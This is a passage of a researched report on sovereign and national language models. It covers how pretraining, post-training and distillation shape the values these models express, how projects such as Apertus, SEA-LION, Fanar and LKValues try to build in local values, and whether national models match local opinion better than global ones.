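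The preferences also spread to other models through distillation, the common practice of training one model on another's answers. Liu and colleagues had models with known leanings answer maths problems, exam questions and puzzles about what words refer to, and then trained smaller "student" models on those answers. Although none of this material asked for opinions, students of the two kinds of teacher differed on the survey questions in the same direction as their teachers. This happened in every combination of task, group and student model, including with students from different model families. A national developer who uses a foreign model to write maths exercises might therefore import some of its values.

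All the groups in this experiment were American, and it used each group's majority answer to represent the whole group. The results are good evidence that post-training can exaggerate a majority and pass on its views, but the experiment didn't test whether the same happens to, for example, Egyptian and American answers about religion.

### What survives from pretraining

Other experiments show that post-training leaves much of a model's earlier learning in place. *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (Yahia, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) followed stereotypes through more than 780 saved versions of language models by comparing the probabilities a model gave to paired sentences, such as one calling Italians lazy and another calling them diligent.

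In the smallest OLMo 2 model, most of the preference for stereotyped sentences appeared in the first 7% of pretraining, while the model was still learning basic language skills. The preference then stayed roughly stable, and post-training changed it only slightly. It was stronger for stereotypes whose words appeared together more often in the pretraining text. Models pretrained on 25 different mixtures of text mostly ended up with similar stereotypes. Yahia and colleagues conclude that developers who want to reduce such biases have to act during pretraining.

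The apparent conflict with Bladon and Bent may arise because the two studies measured different things. Yahia and colleagues compared the probabilities a model assigns to two English sentences, while Bladon and Bent measured which side it takes when asked. A chat model could keep its old word associations while learning to give different answers. Stereotypes about Italians also differ from opinions about divorce, so neither study settles where a model's answers to value questions come from.

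*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) deals more directly with values. It studies reward models, which developers use in post-training to score a chat model's answers. Developers make a reward model by training an existing language model on people's preferences. Researchers had reward models score one-word answers to a question about the greatest thing ever. One based on Google's Gemma gave its highest scores to versions of "Love". Another, based on Meta's Llama, scored "Freedom" highest, although the same developer had trained both on the same preferences.

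Christian and colleagues studied ten reward models and found that those based on Llama gave relatively high scores to words about individual achievement, while those based on Gemma gave relatively high scores to words about relationships. The pretrained versions of Llama and Gemma differed in the same way, before any post-training. Both models come from American companies, so national origin cannot explain the difference.

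The researchers then trained their own reward models on 13,000 to 106,000 comparisons between answers. The Llama and Gemma versions became more alike with more comparisons, but the difference shrank substantially only at about 100,000. Reward models based on Qwen still differed from the other two even after that many. Other researchers trained a separate pair of reward models with a different method, and these still differed strikingly after more than 630,000 comparisons.

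This evidence is hard to weigh against Bladon and Bent's because base models are difficult to question. When Liu and colleagues tried their survey questions on three base models, the models chose the first option at least 94.9% of the time, so the researchers did not interpret the answers as values. A base model that mostly responds to the order of the options may look nearly neutral once researchers average over both orders. Christian and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing the probabilities of single words instead of having the model choose from a list.

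Pretraining therefore probably leaves models with value leanings, which post-training can strengthen, weaken or hide. The near-neutral scores of Bladon and Bent's base models are not enough to rule out the pretraining text as a cause.

### Adding only local text, or only local feedback

The two explanations make different predictions for a country with a limited budget. "Feedback" here includes both example answers and ratings.

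| | Adding only local text | Adding only local feedback |
|---|---|---|
| If the skew comes mainly from pretraining | Answers to value questions move towards local opinion, provided there is enough text and it has local content | Answers improve on the topics covered, but older leanings remain elsewhere |
| If the skew comes mainly from post-training | The model learns more about the country, but its default answers change little after the usual post-training | Default answers move towards local opinion even without new text |

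The Arabic-only models come closest to testing whether training on local-language text is enough to prevent the skew. They still often favored Western items, which suggests that it isn't. The skew could still come from the content of the pretraining text, since much of the Arabic text was about Western subjects. Local newspapers and social media might help more than Wikipedia or translated web pages, at least with cultural knowledge.

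The most encouraging result for local feedback comes from Bhatia and colleagues, who found that example answers changed stated opinions early in training. Christian and colleagues' results are a reason for caution, because if a base model's leanings persist through tens of thousands of comparisons, a small set of local ratings is unlikely to remove them. This directly affects the many national developers who start from a foreign base model.

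None of these experiments trained one copy of a base model only on local text and another only on local feedback, and then asked both the same value questions. Until someone runs that comparison, local example answers seem better for changing a model's default answers, and text with local content seems better for improving its knowledge of the country.

The feedback also has to come from a wide range of people. If Liu and colleagues' result holds outside the United States, a country that collects 70% of its example answers from graduates in the capital could get a model whose answers match those graduates' views more than 70% of the time.

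## How are national models built, and how are values put into them?

Governments usually back national models because they want a model that works well in a local language, keeps sensitive data in the country or doesn't depend on a foreign company. Closing the gap between a model's values and their citizens' values is rarely the main reason. Developers who do want to change a model's values have to write down the values they want, and someone has to approve them. Training a model to adopt these values costs little compared with building one, but the published gains are uneven and partly reflect general skill rather than local values.

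### Why governments want their own models

Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Buy versus Build an LLM*, advise governments on whether to buy access to a commercial model or build their own. Some of these researchers helped build SEA-LION, Singapore's family of models for Southeast Asian languages, or Apertus, a Swiss model. One of their reasons for building is that a foreign model may frame history or national identity in ways that don't fit the country. They also give many reasons unrelated to values. A foreign supplier can raise its prices, change the model or suspend the service. Citizens' data may come under another country's laws, and commercial models often handle small languages badly.

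The teams behind the two models gave mostly practical reasons for building them. In late 2022, Singapore decided to build SEA-LION, mainly to learn how to train large language models. The Swiss project began when the country's publicly funded Alps supercomputer, with 11,000 specialised chips, became available. The Swiss team also wanted to keep Switzerland in control of its AI systems and to show that developers can train a large model while respecting data owners' rights.

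Other projects have similar aims. Pakistan's Urdu model Buraq is meant to keep data in the country, according to The Express Tribune's *Urdu AI model Buraq to keep data at home* (2026). ANI's *Sarvam AI Launches Platform for India-Centric AI Models* (2026) reports that the Indian company Sarvam wants to reduce dependence on overseas models. Gordon (2026), in *‘Sovereign AI’ is really about having a choice*, likewise presents the movement as a search for more than one supplier. The Sri Lankan newspaper The Morning includes culture in its case for a Sinhala model, along with data privacy, national security and continuity of service.

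By late 2026, these projects were at different stages. Portugal had launched Amália, the country's first open-source model according to *Portugal Launches ‘Amália,’ an Open-Source AI Model Built for European Portuguese* (Jungco, 2026). India launched Chariot-1 on 26 November. Prokerala's *Govt launches indigenous Chariot-1 AI foundation models under IndiaAI Mission* (2026) reports that the developer of Chariot-1, one of the first four teams the government chose, pretrained both a language model and a speech model from scratch. Ukraine's model, Syaivo, had fallen behind schedule, and Економічна правда's *"Сяйво" не зійшло за графіком* gave November 2026 as the new launch date.

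A national model can influence only the people who use it. Lu and colleagues point out that neither Singapore nor Switzerland requires anyone to use its model, and that three American companies hold 88% of the market for supplying models to businesses. They suggest that governments concentrate on uses that companies neglect, such as public services in minority languages.

### Starting from scratch or from an existing model

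A developer can pretrain a new model or continue training a base model released by someone else. The table compares the two approaches. It gives the amount of text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the computing in GPU-hours. One GPU-hour is one specialised chip running for an hour.

| Model | Starting point | Training text | Computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 70B (2025) | From scratch | 15 trillion tokens | about 6 million GPU-hours |
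| Soofi S (2026) | From scratch | 27 trillion tokens | at most 614,000 GPU-hours |
| SEA-LION v3 70B | Meta's Llama | 200 billion tokens | about 76,000 GPU-hours |

The figures for Apertus and SEA-LION come from Lu and colleagues. The upper limit for Soofi S, a German model, assumes that the Soofi-Team (2026) used all of its 512 chips without a break from 24 March to 13 May 2026. The three projects used different chips, so the comparison is rough.

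Adapting Llama to make SEA-LION v3 took about one-eightieth as much computing as training Apertus. Lu and colleagues' figures for Olmo 3.1, an American model, imply a price of about $2 per GPU-hour. At that price, training Apertus would cost around $12 million and training SEA-LION v3 around $150,000. These amounts exclude salaries, data and failed experiments. Lu and colleagues cite an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that developing a model takes 1.2 to 4 times as much computing as the final training run.

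Soofi S needed much less computing than Apertus, partly because of its design. The Decoder's *German AI consortium releases Soofi S, an open 30B model* (2026) reports that the model uses only 3.2 billion of its 31.6 billion parameters for each token. The consortium later documented a contamination incident, which usually means that test questions got into the training data, so the model's high scores call for some caution.

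SEA-LION's developers have tried both approaches. They pretrained the first version from scratch, partly because the licence for Meta's original LLaMA did not allow commercial use. By the second version, more open models had suitable licences, and the leading companies were training on far more text than a government team could legally collect. The developers therefore continued pretraining existing base models, using regional text because the models' original training data contained too little Khmer, Burmese and Lao. They increased the model's size to 70 billion parameters in version 3, then reduced it to 27 billion in version 4 because users in the region wanted a model that was cheaper to run.

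A national model built on a foreign base model probably inherits some of that model's leanings, as the reward models studied by Christian and colleagues did. Training from scratch avoids this but doesn't make the model's values local, because developers still need example answers for post-training. The Apertus team used about 4.2 million examples, including almost 300,000 from WildChat, the collection of chatbot conversations that made Llama's answers more neutral in experiments by Bhatia and colleagues.

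A sovereign model may also have no deliberately chosen values. Germany's economics ministry funded Soofi S (Droste, Fitzek and colleagues, 2026, *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English*). It is intended for organisations that want to analyse technical documents, write code or run industrial processes on their own computers. The consortium first released it as a base model for others to adapt, according to DFKI's *Soofi announces model for industrial AI in Europe*. Anyone who turns it into an assistant will choose the example answers it is trained on, which will shape many of its opinions.

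### How local is the training data?

A model's nationality can be a poor guide to what is in its training data. Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025) trained Apertus, a Swiss model, on text in 1,811 languages, about 40% of it not in English. They aimed to serve speakers of many languages, not just Swiss users, and they list collections of Swiss material that they did not use in pretraining.

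This may help explain why Apertus scored lower than some foreign models on a test of knowledge about Switzerland, which the Apertus team wrote in English and four Swiss languages. Before post-training, the larger Apertus model scored 60.2%, compared with 68.6% for Llama 3.1 70B and 72.7% for Alibaba's Qwen2.5 72B. The smaller Apertus model scored 62.1%, so model size does not explain the gap.

Local material made up a small part of post-training too. The largest part of it was 46,170 examples in Romansh, a national language with about 60,000 speakers and six main written varieties. These examples, others in Swiss German dialects, and 226 questions and answers about the project's principles made up 1.3% of the example answers. The Romansh data may still matter a great deal to Romansh speakers, since larger companies have little commercial reason to collect it.

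SEA-LION v3 used a more regional mixture of training data. Lu and colleagues report 4.5 million instruction-answer pairs in Southeast Asian languages and 12.3 million in English, with English making up 73% of the total. English examples are plentiful and help a model learn to follow instructions, but they may also affect the opinions it expresses.

Even measuring how well a model handles a local language and culture takes local work. SEA-LION's developers found no good tests for Lao or Khmer and had to create their own. Using another model to mark the answers would have been cheaper, but Lu and colleagues describe a chicken-and-egg problem, since a model can judge answers about Khmer culture only if it already knows the culture well.

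According to *Fanar* (2025), the Qatar Computing Research Institute trained one of Qatar's first Fanar models, with 7 billion parameters, from scratch on nearly a trillion tokens of Arabic, English and computer code. Brazil has about twenty times as many people as Portugal, so a model can be fluent in Portuguese and still sound Brazilian. Portugal's decision to build a model for European Portuguese reflects this problem.

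### Who decides what the values are?

The Apertus team wrote a charter of 11 articles that draws on Swiss constitutional values such as neutrality, consensus and federalism. Most of the articles would suit an assistant in any country. They call for accurate answers, courtesy, protection from harm and human control. Others are more recognisably Swiss, such as the one on preferring consensus to "winner-take-all outcomes", local decisions to central ones and careful steps to abrupt change.

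The charter instructs the model to acknowledge several world-views, avoid favouring one culture over another and not take sides too soon. It doesn't say whether divorce or abortion is acceptable. A model that followed it perfectly would be more even-handed, but its survey answers would not necessarily be closer to those of Swiss people.

To check that the public agreed with the charter, Hernández-Cano and colleagues surveyed 163 Swiss residents recruited through the online platform Prolific and a university laboratory. They asked respondents whether chatbots should follow each article. Among non-neutral answers, agreement averaged 97.3% and was at least 92.6% for every article. The researchers conclude that the charter captures shared Swiss values.

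The survey is good evidence that few of these residents objected to the charter, but it doesn't show that the values are particularly Swiss. The researchers did not survey people in other countries, and people almost anywhere would probably want accurate and harmless answers. When asked to rank the articles, respondents put verified facts and sound reasoning first, and the article on consensus and local decisions was among those they considered less important. The team plans to let other institutions and the public help revise the charter.

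The Chinese government's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which took effect in August 2023, require providers to uphold "core socialist values", an official list that includes patriotism, harmony and the rule of law. They also prohibit content such as calls to overthrow the socialist system. These rules apply to private companies as well as public projects. But a company can follow them without matching Chinese opinion on family or work, which may be why DeepSeek's models could give such American answers to Hofstede's questionnaire.

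Developers at a Qatari university built Fanar with sponsorship from the country's communications ministry. The project draws partly on religion. The current version, described in *Fanar 2.0* (2026), sends questions about Islam to specialised components for religious law, passages from the Quran, prayer times, and calculations of inheritance and zakat, the alms that Muslims must give. A separate filter, FanarGuard, checks users' messages and the models' answers for safety and "cultural alignment".

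Answers that follow religious sources can differ from public opinion, because many believers hold views that scholars of their religion would reject, and Qatar also has residents of other faiths. A user who asks how Islamic law divides an estate wants the religious answer, but one who asks whether to divorce may not.

*LKValues* (Muthugala, Supryadi and colleagues, 2026) began with an online survey of Sri Lankan residents in Sinhala, Tamil and English. It included questions from the World Values Survey, Hofstede's questionnaire and the Political Compass, an online test of political views. The researchers also used language models to suggest values that these international questionnaires might have missed. The survey covered 51 values, and the researchers kept the 40 that more than half of the respondents endorsed, including hospitality, modesty, patriotism, multiculturalism and respect for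 authority.

Residents had more influence here than in Switzerland, because their answers removed 11 values from the list. But only 205 volunteers took part, and some ethnic and religious groups had few participants. The majority rule also excludes values that matter a lot only to a minority. A team at Tianjin University in China, not a government, led the project with colleagues in Sri Lanka, New Zealand and the United States.

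### Training a model to follow a charter

To apply their charter, Hernández-Cano and colleagues first needed prompts where values affect the answer. They used Qwen3 32B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, to sort existing prompts into controversial and uncontroversial ones. The sorting was 73% accurate against 800 human labels, though the human labellers agreed unanimously on only 52% of the prompts. After adding prompts from other collections, the team had 72,698 controversial ones.

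Five Llama and Qwen models then wrote answers as invented people, including one whose character followed the charter. Apertus also wrote ten answers of its own to each prompt. Qwen3 32B, given the full charter, rated every answer from 1 to 9.

The training method used these ratings to compare each answer with the ten that Apertus had written. Let R be the share of those ten with a rating no higher than that of the answer in question. The method aims for this change in the answer's probability:

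new probability / old probability = exp(R/β) / Z, where Z = β(exp(1/β) − 1)

The number β controls how far the model may move from its earlier behaviour. With β = 1, an answer that matches or beats all ten would become 1.58 times as likely, and an answer that matches or beats only one of them would become 0.64 times as likely. The team used a much smaller β, which favours the best answers more strongly.

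The Apertus team used a Chinese model to judge which answers followed the principles that Swiss residents had approved. The model may have applied the principles well, but Liu and colleagues found that a model can pick up leanings from another model's answers. Apertus could therefore have absorbed some of the values of Llama and Qwen.

*Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) describes a different method for the version released in October 2026. The model answers a question, and a judge reads the answer and the charter and writes advice on how to improve the answer. The researchers then add this advice to the question and measure how likely the model is to write each word of its original answer. Finally, they train the model to assign similar probabilities without the advice, so that, in effect, it learns to behave as if someone had already reminded it of the charter.

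The training used only 8,354 prompts about safety and took two hours on 128 chips, or 256 GPU-hours. More prompts made no measurable difference. Apertus followed the charter better when it criticised its own answers than when another Qwen model judged them, with a win rate of 73.2% against 67.4%, but its maths scores fell by about 3%. The researchers chose the Qwen model as the judge to protect Apertus's maths performance.

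Only the smaller model, with 8 billion parameters, went through this stage before release. The larger model got worse at maths in early trials, so the team skipped the stage for that model. They later traced the problem to inconsistent settings for splitting text into tokens. After they corrected the settings, the method raised the larger model's charter score by 2.4% but lowered its chat score by 1.2%.

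Training that did not use the charter improved charter scores much more. Before the charter stage, Xu and colleagues trained both models to prefer better answers to ordinary prompts, which raised the smaller model's score by 22.5 points and the larger model's by 21.3. In this training, the smaller model was rewarded only for helpfulness, again as judged by a Qwen model. Charter scores therefore seem to measure mostly whether a model is a good assistant, which makes sense because much of the charter is about accuracy, clarity and courtesy.

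### Training on examples of local values

Muthugala and colleagues used Sri Lankan news to turn their list of 40 values into training examples. They started with 73,068 articles from 2009 to 2023, a period that includes the end of the civil war, the Easter Sunday bombings and the pandemic. GPT-5 mini, a small OpenAI model, matched 46,717 articles to a value and rewrote them as short situations, each with an explanation of how it supports that value. They then translated roughly 150,000 English examples into Sinhala with Google Translate. Three Sri Lankan annotators checked samples of 100 and mostly agreed with one another.

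Every explanation describes how a situation supports a value. The examples never show two values in conflict, such as accountability and respect for authority after an official makes a mistake. A model trained on them could learn to recognise Sri Lankan values without learning how Sri Lankans choose between them. Tamil speakers took part in the survey, but the project has no Tamil training examples or test questions yet.

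The researchers tested the models on 1,000 items in English and Sinhala. Each item contains two statements, and the model has to decide whether the first, the second, both or neither is justifiable. The base models often failed to give a valid answer, so training can raise a score just by teaching a model the right format. The last two columns of the table correct for this by dividing each score by the share of valid answers.

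| Model | All answers: before | All answers: after | Valid answers only: before | Valid answers only: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 4B, full training | 61.0% | 86.3% | 74.6% | 86.3% |
| Qwen3.5 4B, light training | 61.0% | 79.0% | 74.6% | 79.5% |
| Qwen3.5 9B, light training | 64.5% | 73.6% | 74.8% | 74.5% |
| Aya Expanse 8B, light training | 73.4% | 56.9% | 73.5% | 57.0% |

Full training adjusts all of a model's parameters, while light training adjusts only a small added set. The smaller Qwen model improved by 25 points with full training, but about half of that gain came from giving answers in a valid format, as did all of the larger Qwen model's gain. Aya Expanse, a multilingual model from the Canadian company Cohere, got much worse, mostly in Sinhala. Muthugala and colleagues suggest that it needed different settings, and that learning to write explanations did not prepare it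 to choose between statements. Aya Expanse did well when asked to write explanations in English.

Google's Gemma 4 31B, which had no Sri Lankan training, scored highest at 95.3%, and three other large models scored above 91%. Telling the models to judge by Sri Lankan values instead of universal ones made little difference. The test therefore seems to depend mostly on understanding Sinhala and making judgements that people in many countries would share. A general-purpose model might not have done so well if the test had focused on questions that divide Sri Lankans from Americans, as Agarwal and colleagues did for India.

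The result for the smallest Qwen model is still useful to a developer with little money. Its Sinhala score rose from 49.1% to 80.1%, and a model of that size can run on modest hardware. But the gain is better evidence that the model improved at Sinhala than that its values changed.

### Survey answers, local ratings and steering

Developers can also train models directly on survey answers. For example, if 65% of Indians say that divorce is unacceptable, the training set could include that answer 65 times out of 100. The data are cheap because surveys already cover more than a hundred countries. Muthugala and colleagues warn that models can adapt too closely to such narrow data. Training may also exaggerate the majority view, as Liu and colleagues found. The survey-trained models that Yao and colleagues tested were still a poor substitute for asking people.

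Ratings by local people are more expensive because someone has to read and compare every pair of answers. Christian and colleagues needed around 100,000 comparisons to shrink inherited differences substantially. The expense may be why developers so often have another model do the rating, as the Apertus team did. The answers in each pair must also differ in the values they express, or local raters can only teach the model a style.

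Steering changes a model's internal numbers while it is answering. Researchers can record these numbers in one layer when the model answers as an Egyptian and again when it answers as an American. The average difference between the two sets, v, gives a direction from one to the other. Adding a multiple of it to the layer's usual numbers, h, should push later answers towards the Egyptian ones:

h′ = h + αv

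A larger α strengthens the push, and too large a value can make the text incoherent. The method needs very little computing and no retraining, but it requires access to the model's internals, which companies that sell a model over the internet normally don't provide. The direction cannot be more accurate than the model's representation of Egyptians, so steering may reproduce the same stereotypes as cultural framing.

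### Prompts, retrieval and filters

Giving the model instructions each time it runs is the approach that takes the fewest resources. Hernández-Cano and colleagues recommend a standing prompt for Apertus that summarises the charter and includes instructions to emphasise consensus and to write German without the letter ß, as the Swiss do. Apertus is open, so anyone running it can change or delete this prompt. Naming a country in the prompt usually moves answers towards that country's values, but often not far enough.

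With retrieval, a program searches a chosen collection of documents and gives the model the relevant passages before it answers. The first version of Fanar already used this for religious questions. Retrieval works best when a document contains the answer, as with rules on inheritance or a country's tax law. It helps less with questions that no document can answer, such as whether a user should accept a job abroad or stay with ageing parents.

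Retrieval can also be safer than relying on what a model has learned. Lu and colleagues describe a legal chatbot that New York City built for over $600,000 and shut down after it gave unreliable advice. They suggest that in such cases a government may do better to combine a reliable commercial model with a controlled set of documents.

A filter such as FanarGuard checks a model's answers without changing the model. It can block an offensive reply, but it cannot make the remaining replies more typical of Qatari opinion. For example, a filter that looks for offence will let through individualist advice about marriage if the advice is politely worded.

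### Local versions of global models

A government can also ask a global company to adapt its model. OpenAI offers this through its OpenAI for Countries programme, with a goal of ten projects in the first phase (OpenAI, 2025). Participating governments help pay for data centres, and OpenAI consults the American authorities about where it can offer its technology, according to CADE's *OpenAI launches OpenAI for Countries to promote democratic AI worldwide*. A country that joins gets a more capable model than it could build itself, but it still depends on a foreign supplier and, to some extent, on American export policy.

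OpenAI's *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026) describes a pilot in Estonia, where the company is adapting a version of ChatGPT for students to the local curriculum and teaching methods. It also sets limits on local changes. No version may help with severe harms such as persecution or mass surveillance, or exclude people from civic life. In OpenAI's own consumer products, including ChatGPT, localisation may change the language or tone, but not "the substance or balance of facts presented". If the law requires OpenAI to leave something out, it must disclose in the reply what kind of information is missing and why. It must also identify anything it has added.

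These limits are clearer for facts than for values. OpenAI wants local versions to reflect "cultural norms and values", and a question such as whether divorce is justifiable has no factual answer, so an Estonian and an Emirati version could presumably give different advice about marriage without breaking the rule on facts. The stricter commitments cover only OpenAI's own consumer products. A government that builds a separate service on an OpenAI model would have more freedom, though the limits on severe harms would still apply.

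The United Arab Emirates may test those limits. eWeek's *OpenAI Looks to Localize ChatGPT for UAE Market* reports that OpenAI is adapting ChatGPT to the local Arabic dialect and restricting its content to fit Emirati law. It also relays a claim by the news outlet Semafor that one person involved wants the chatbot to "project a political line consistent with the monarchy's". OpenAI plans to keep offering its standard ChatGPT there too.

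OpenAI could restrict some topics and tell users about it without breaking its published rules. Promoting the monarchy's position would be much harder to reconcile with those rules. OpenAI has also promised never to deliberately compromise ChatGPT's objectivity through hidden instructions. Whether the Emirati version keeps these commitments will depend on how OpenAI trains it. Users can inspect how an open model like Apertus was trained, but they cannot do this for the Emirati version.

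## Do national models hold local values better than global ones?

In most independent tests, national models do not reflect local values better than global ones. In the most detailed test, on India, none of the six Indian models clearly leaned towards Indian opinion when asked in English. National models compare better on knowledge. Some Korean and Chinese models score higher on questions about their own country than most foreign models do, but a strong global model often scores higher still.

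### Indian models and Indian opinion

Agarwal and colleagues compared six Indian models with six global ones. The Indian models were Sarvam-M, Nanda, Krutrim-2, Airavata, Aryabhatta and Gajendra, which have between 7 and 24 billion parameters. Five of the global models were in the same size range, and the sixth was GPT-4o. The study first appeared in 2025 with fewer models. The January 2026 version has all twelve and adds a writing experiment.

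Their main test of values used the 94 opinion questions that divide Indians from Americans. For each question, they scored how similar the model's answers were to each country's, using the similarity measure from Durmus and colleagues. They then calculated which country the model leaned towards:

tilt = (similarity to India − similarity to the United States) / (1 − similarity between India and the United States)

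The denominator is the largest lead that either country could have on that question. If Indians and Americans nearly agree, no model can be much closer to one than to the other, so dividing by this number makes the questions comparable. A model would score +1 if it matched Indian answers exactly and −1 if it matched American answers exactly.

Suppose a model has a similarity of 0.5 to India and 0.7 to the United States, and the two countries have a similarity of 0.6 to each other. The tilt is (0.5 − 0.7) / (1 − 0.6) = −0.5, so the model leans towards the United States by half the maximum possible amount.

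Before this division, all the global models leaned towards American opinion, excluding GPT-4o, which the researchers could not score because they could not get the necessary probabilities. Three Indian models, Sarvam-M, Krutrim-2 and Nanda, also leaned that way, while the other three scored close to zero. After the division, Sarvam-M's average tilt was −0.22, further towards the United States than Mistral 3.1's, the French model it is built on. No model had a statistically significant tilt towards India.

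Changing the prompt made little difference. Telling the models to answer as an average Indian moved the tilt by 0.02 on average, and asking entirely in Hindi moved it by 0.06. In Hindi, Aryabhatta and Gajendra did lean towards India, but only by 0.07 and 0.04.

A tilt near zero can mean a model is equally close to both countries or equally far from both. A model that picked answers at random could also score about zero. Airavata and Gajendra performed near chance on a separate test of etiquette, so they may appear neutral because they are poor at answering questions.

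The measure also favours the country whose people agree more with one another, because models tend to give the same answer every time. On the question about military rule, a model that always answered "very bad", the most common American answer, would have a tilt of −0.66. One that always answered "very good", the most common Indian answer, would have a tilt of only +0.45, because Indians were more divided. Some of the average tilt towards the United States could therefore come from overconfidence, but that doesn't explain why Sarvam-M gave the American answer.

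On another question, Sarvam-M's answers were more spread out but still closer to Americans' than to Indians'. When asked how much of a danger Iran's government was to peace, its answers were 48% "a great danger" and 48% "moderate danger", compared with 51% and 37% among Americans and 13% and 33% among Indians.

### Is an average American closer to Indians than an Indian model is?

Agarwal and colleagues also placed the twelve models on the cultural map, and none landed in India's quarter, which combines traditional and survival values. Aryabhatta was about as traditional as India but closer to Western countries on self-expression. Gajendra was similar to India on self-expression but closer to Western countries on tradition.

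The study's most striking claim is that an average American is a better proxy for Indian values than any Indian model. On the map, the point for the United States is closer to the point for India than any of the six Indian models' points are. The "average American" is a national average on ten questions, so the claim doesn't mean that a typical American would answer questions about India better than the models.

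The claim is also true only of the models' default answers. With some of the other prompts, Sarvam-M was closer to India than the United States is. But its base model, Mistral 3.1, was closer still, so Sarvam-M's position probably came from the base model rather than from its Indian training. Sarvam-M was also still closer to the United States than to India with all three kinds of prompt.

Such fine comparisons are doubtful, because *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* found that a change of tone alone moved one small model by up to 2.4 units. Agarwal and colleagues collected 100 answers to each question, ten for each of ten instructions, but tone may still have affected their results.

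The evidence that none of the Indian models is close to India is fairly good, because noise alone would be unlikely to keep all twelve models out of India's quarter. There is weaker evidence that each of them is further from India than the United States is.

Telling models to answer as an average Indian also had less effect on Indian models than on global ones. It brought the global models about 20% closer to India on average, but the Indian models only 6% closer. Asking in Hindi brought the Indian models 18% closer, but mainly because it moved them towards the United States, which lies in roughly the same direction as India.

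### What Indian training did to knowledge of India

Four of the Indian models were adapted from global models that are also in the study, so Agarwal and colleagues could check what the Indian training added. The table shows the share of questions about each country's customs that the models answered correctly before and after adaptation.

| Global model | Indian adaptation | Questions about India | Questions about the United States |
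|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | Gajendra | 57% → 45% | 69% → 59% |
| Llama 2 7B | Airavata | 57% → 52% | 69% → 70% |
| Gemma 7B | Aryabhatta | 50% → 53% | 82% → 74% |
| Mistral 3.1 24B | Sarvam-M | 81% → 79% | 92% → 87% |

Only Aryabhatta improved on the questions about India. There were just 46 of them, so its gain and Sarvam-M's loss each amount to about one question. The table suggests that adaptation added little. It is weaker evidence that adaptation did harm, except perhaps in Gajendra's case.

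Sarvam-M lost much more on etiquette. The researchers gave the models 29 short scenes set in India and asked whether someone's behaviour was acceptable. Mistral 3.1 answered 61% correctly and Sarvam-M only 35%, close to the 33% expected from guessing. In one scene, a guest passes the salt using only her left hand, which many Indians consider disrespectful. Mistral answered that this was unacceptable, and Sarvam-M answered that it was fine.

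The writing experiment tested whether this matters to users. The researchers asked 115 Indians to write four short texts each, including essays about a favourite food, festival and public figure. Some wrote without help, while others received suggestions from either GPT-4o or Sarvam-M as they typed. The researchers then measured how similar the assisted texts were to the unassisted ones by comparing a language model's numerical representations of them.

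Texts written with Sarvam-M were slightly closer to unassisted Indian writing than those written with GPT-4o (0.575 against 0.559). However, 92% of Sarvam-M's first suggestions for foods and public figures were not Indian. They included pizza, sushi and Oprah Winfrey. For festivals, Sarvam-M usually suggested Diwali, while GPT-4o suggested Christmas. But when one participant chose India's Independence Day, Sarvam-M proposed celebrating with a barbecue, as Americans do on theirs.

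When the researchers told Sarvam-M that it was helping an Indian, all of its first suggestions were Indian. The descriptions still read like a tourist brochure, with phrases such as "spices that tell a story". The texts did not become closer to unassisted Indian writing by a statistically significant amount.

### Korean, Thai and Chinese exams

Chae, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Socio-Cultural Alignment and Technical Safety of Sovereign LLMs*, compared ten models in six languages. They used between 100 and 227 multiple-choice questions per language, taken from sources such as citizenship tests, school exams and civil-service exams. These questions test knowledge, not values. Here are the scores of seven of the models in three of the languages:

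| Model | Korean | Thai | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (United States) | 87.6% | 72.7% | 81.7% |
| HyperClovaX (South Korea) | 71.7% | 46.7% | 54.1% |
| Qwen2 72B (China) | 55.9% | 63.9% | 85.3% |
| Exaone 3 7.8B (South Korea) | 44.8% | 38.8% | 53.2% |
| Qwen2 7B (China) | 42.8% | 47.6% | 85.3% |
| Llama 3 8B (United States) | 37.9% | 47.1% | 45.9% |
| Typhoon 8B (Thailand) | 35.9% | 45.8% | 46.8% |

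A domestic model came first only in Chinese. GPT-4o beat HyperClovaX, from the Korean company Naver, by 16 points in Korean and Thailand's Typhoon by 27 points in Thai. Typhoon is adapted from Llama 3 8B but scored slightly lower than Llama in Thai. Most of the Indian models also scored below their base models on Indian customs.

The comparison with GPT-4o puts the smaller models at a disadvantage, partly because some questions test general subjects such as maths and science, where a stronger model has an advantage regardless of what it knows about Korea. The Korean models did well against the other models. HyperClovaX was 14 points ahead of every model except GPT-4o in Korean, and Exaone led the models with 8 billion parameters or fewer.

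Native speakers also rated the models' answers to open questions and their continuations of passages from well-known novels, without knowing which model wrote them. GPT-4o's Korean answers averaged 4.8 out of 5 for cultural fit, and HyperClovaX's averaged 4.3. On the Korean stories, HyperClovaX scored higher, with 4.7 to GPT-4o's 4.3. The six languages had only 15 raters in total, so differences of this size could easily be due to chance. The gap was larger in Thai, where GPT-4o averaged 4.0 and Typhoon 3.0 on both tasks.

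Chae and colleagues also found that national models often had weaker safeguards against harmful requests than leading global models.

### Newer and larger national models

Most of the models in these two studies are now old, and national developers have since released much larger ones. *XL-SafetyBench* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compared 27 local models from nine countries with ten global models, such as GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. The local models included Sarvam's 105-billion-parameter model, South Korea's A.X-K1 and K-EXAONE, Japan's LLM-jp-4, and the United Arab Emirates' Jais 2.

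Their cultural test checks whether a model points out a local taboo the user hasn't asked about. For example, someone in Turkey might ask for help with a longer task and mention in passing that they plan to throw away some bread, which many Turks consider disrespectful. Native speakers selected 100 such requests for each country. A model's score is the share of its relevant replies that point out the problem.

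The global models averaged 49.9%. Most of the local models scored below 15%, and several, including France's Lucie and Germany's Teuken, scored zero. Several large local models also did much worse than the leading global ones, so being large was not enough to close the gap.

Two global models were just as weak, so the gap is not simply between local and global models. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick scored 11.5% and Mistral Large 3 scored 13.8%, compared with 76.1% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Mistral Large 3 recognised only 11% of the French taboos, although its developer is French.

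The global models could often recognise a taboo that they had failed to mention, so a low score doesn't prove that a model lacks the information. When Choi and colleagues asked about the same taboos more directly, these models recognised 83.2% of them. The test may also favour the leading American models, because the researchers used them to find the taboos and write the requests. A taboo that OpenAI's research tool could not find on the web was unlikely to be included.

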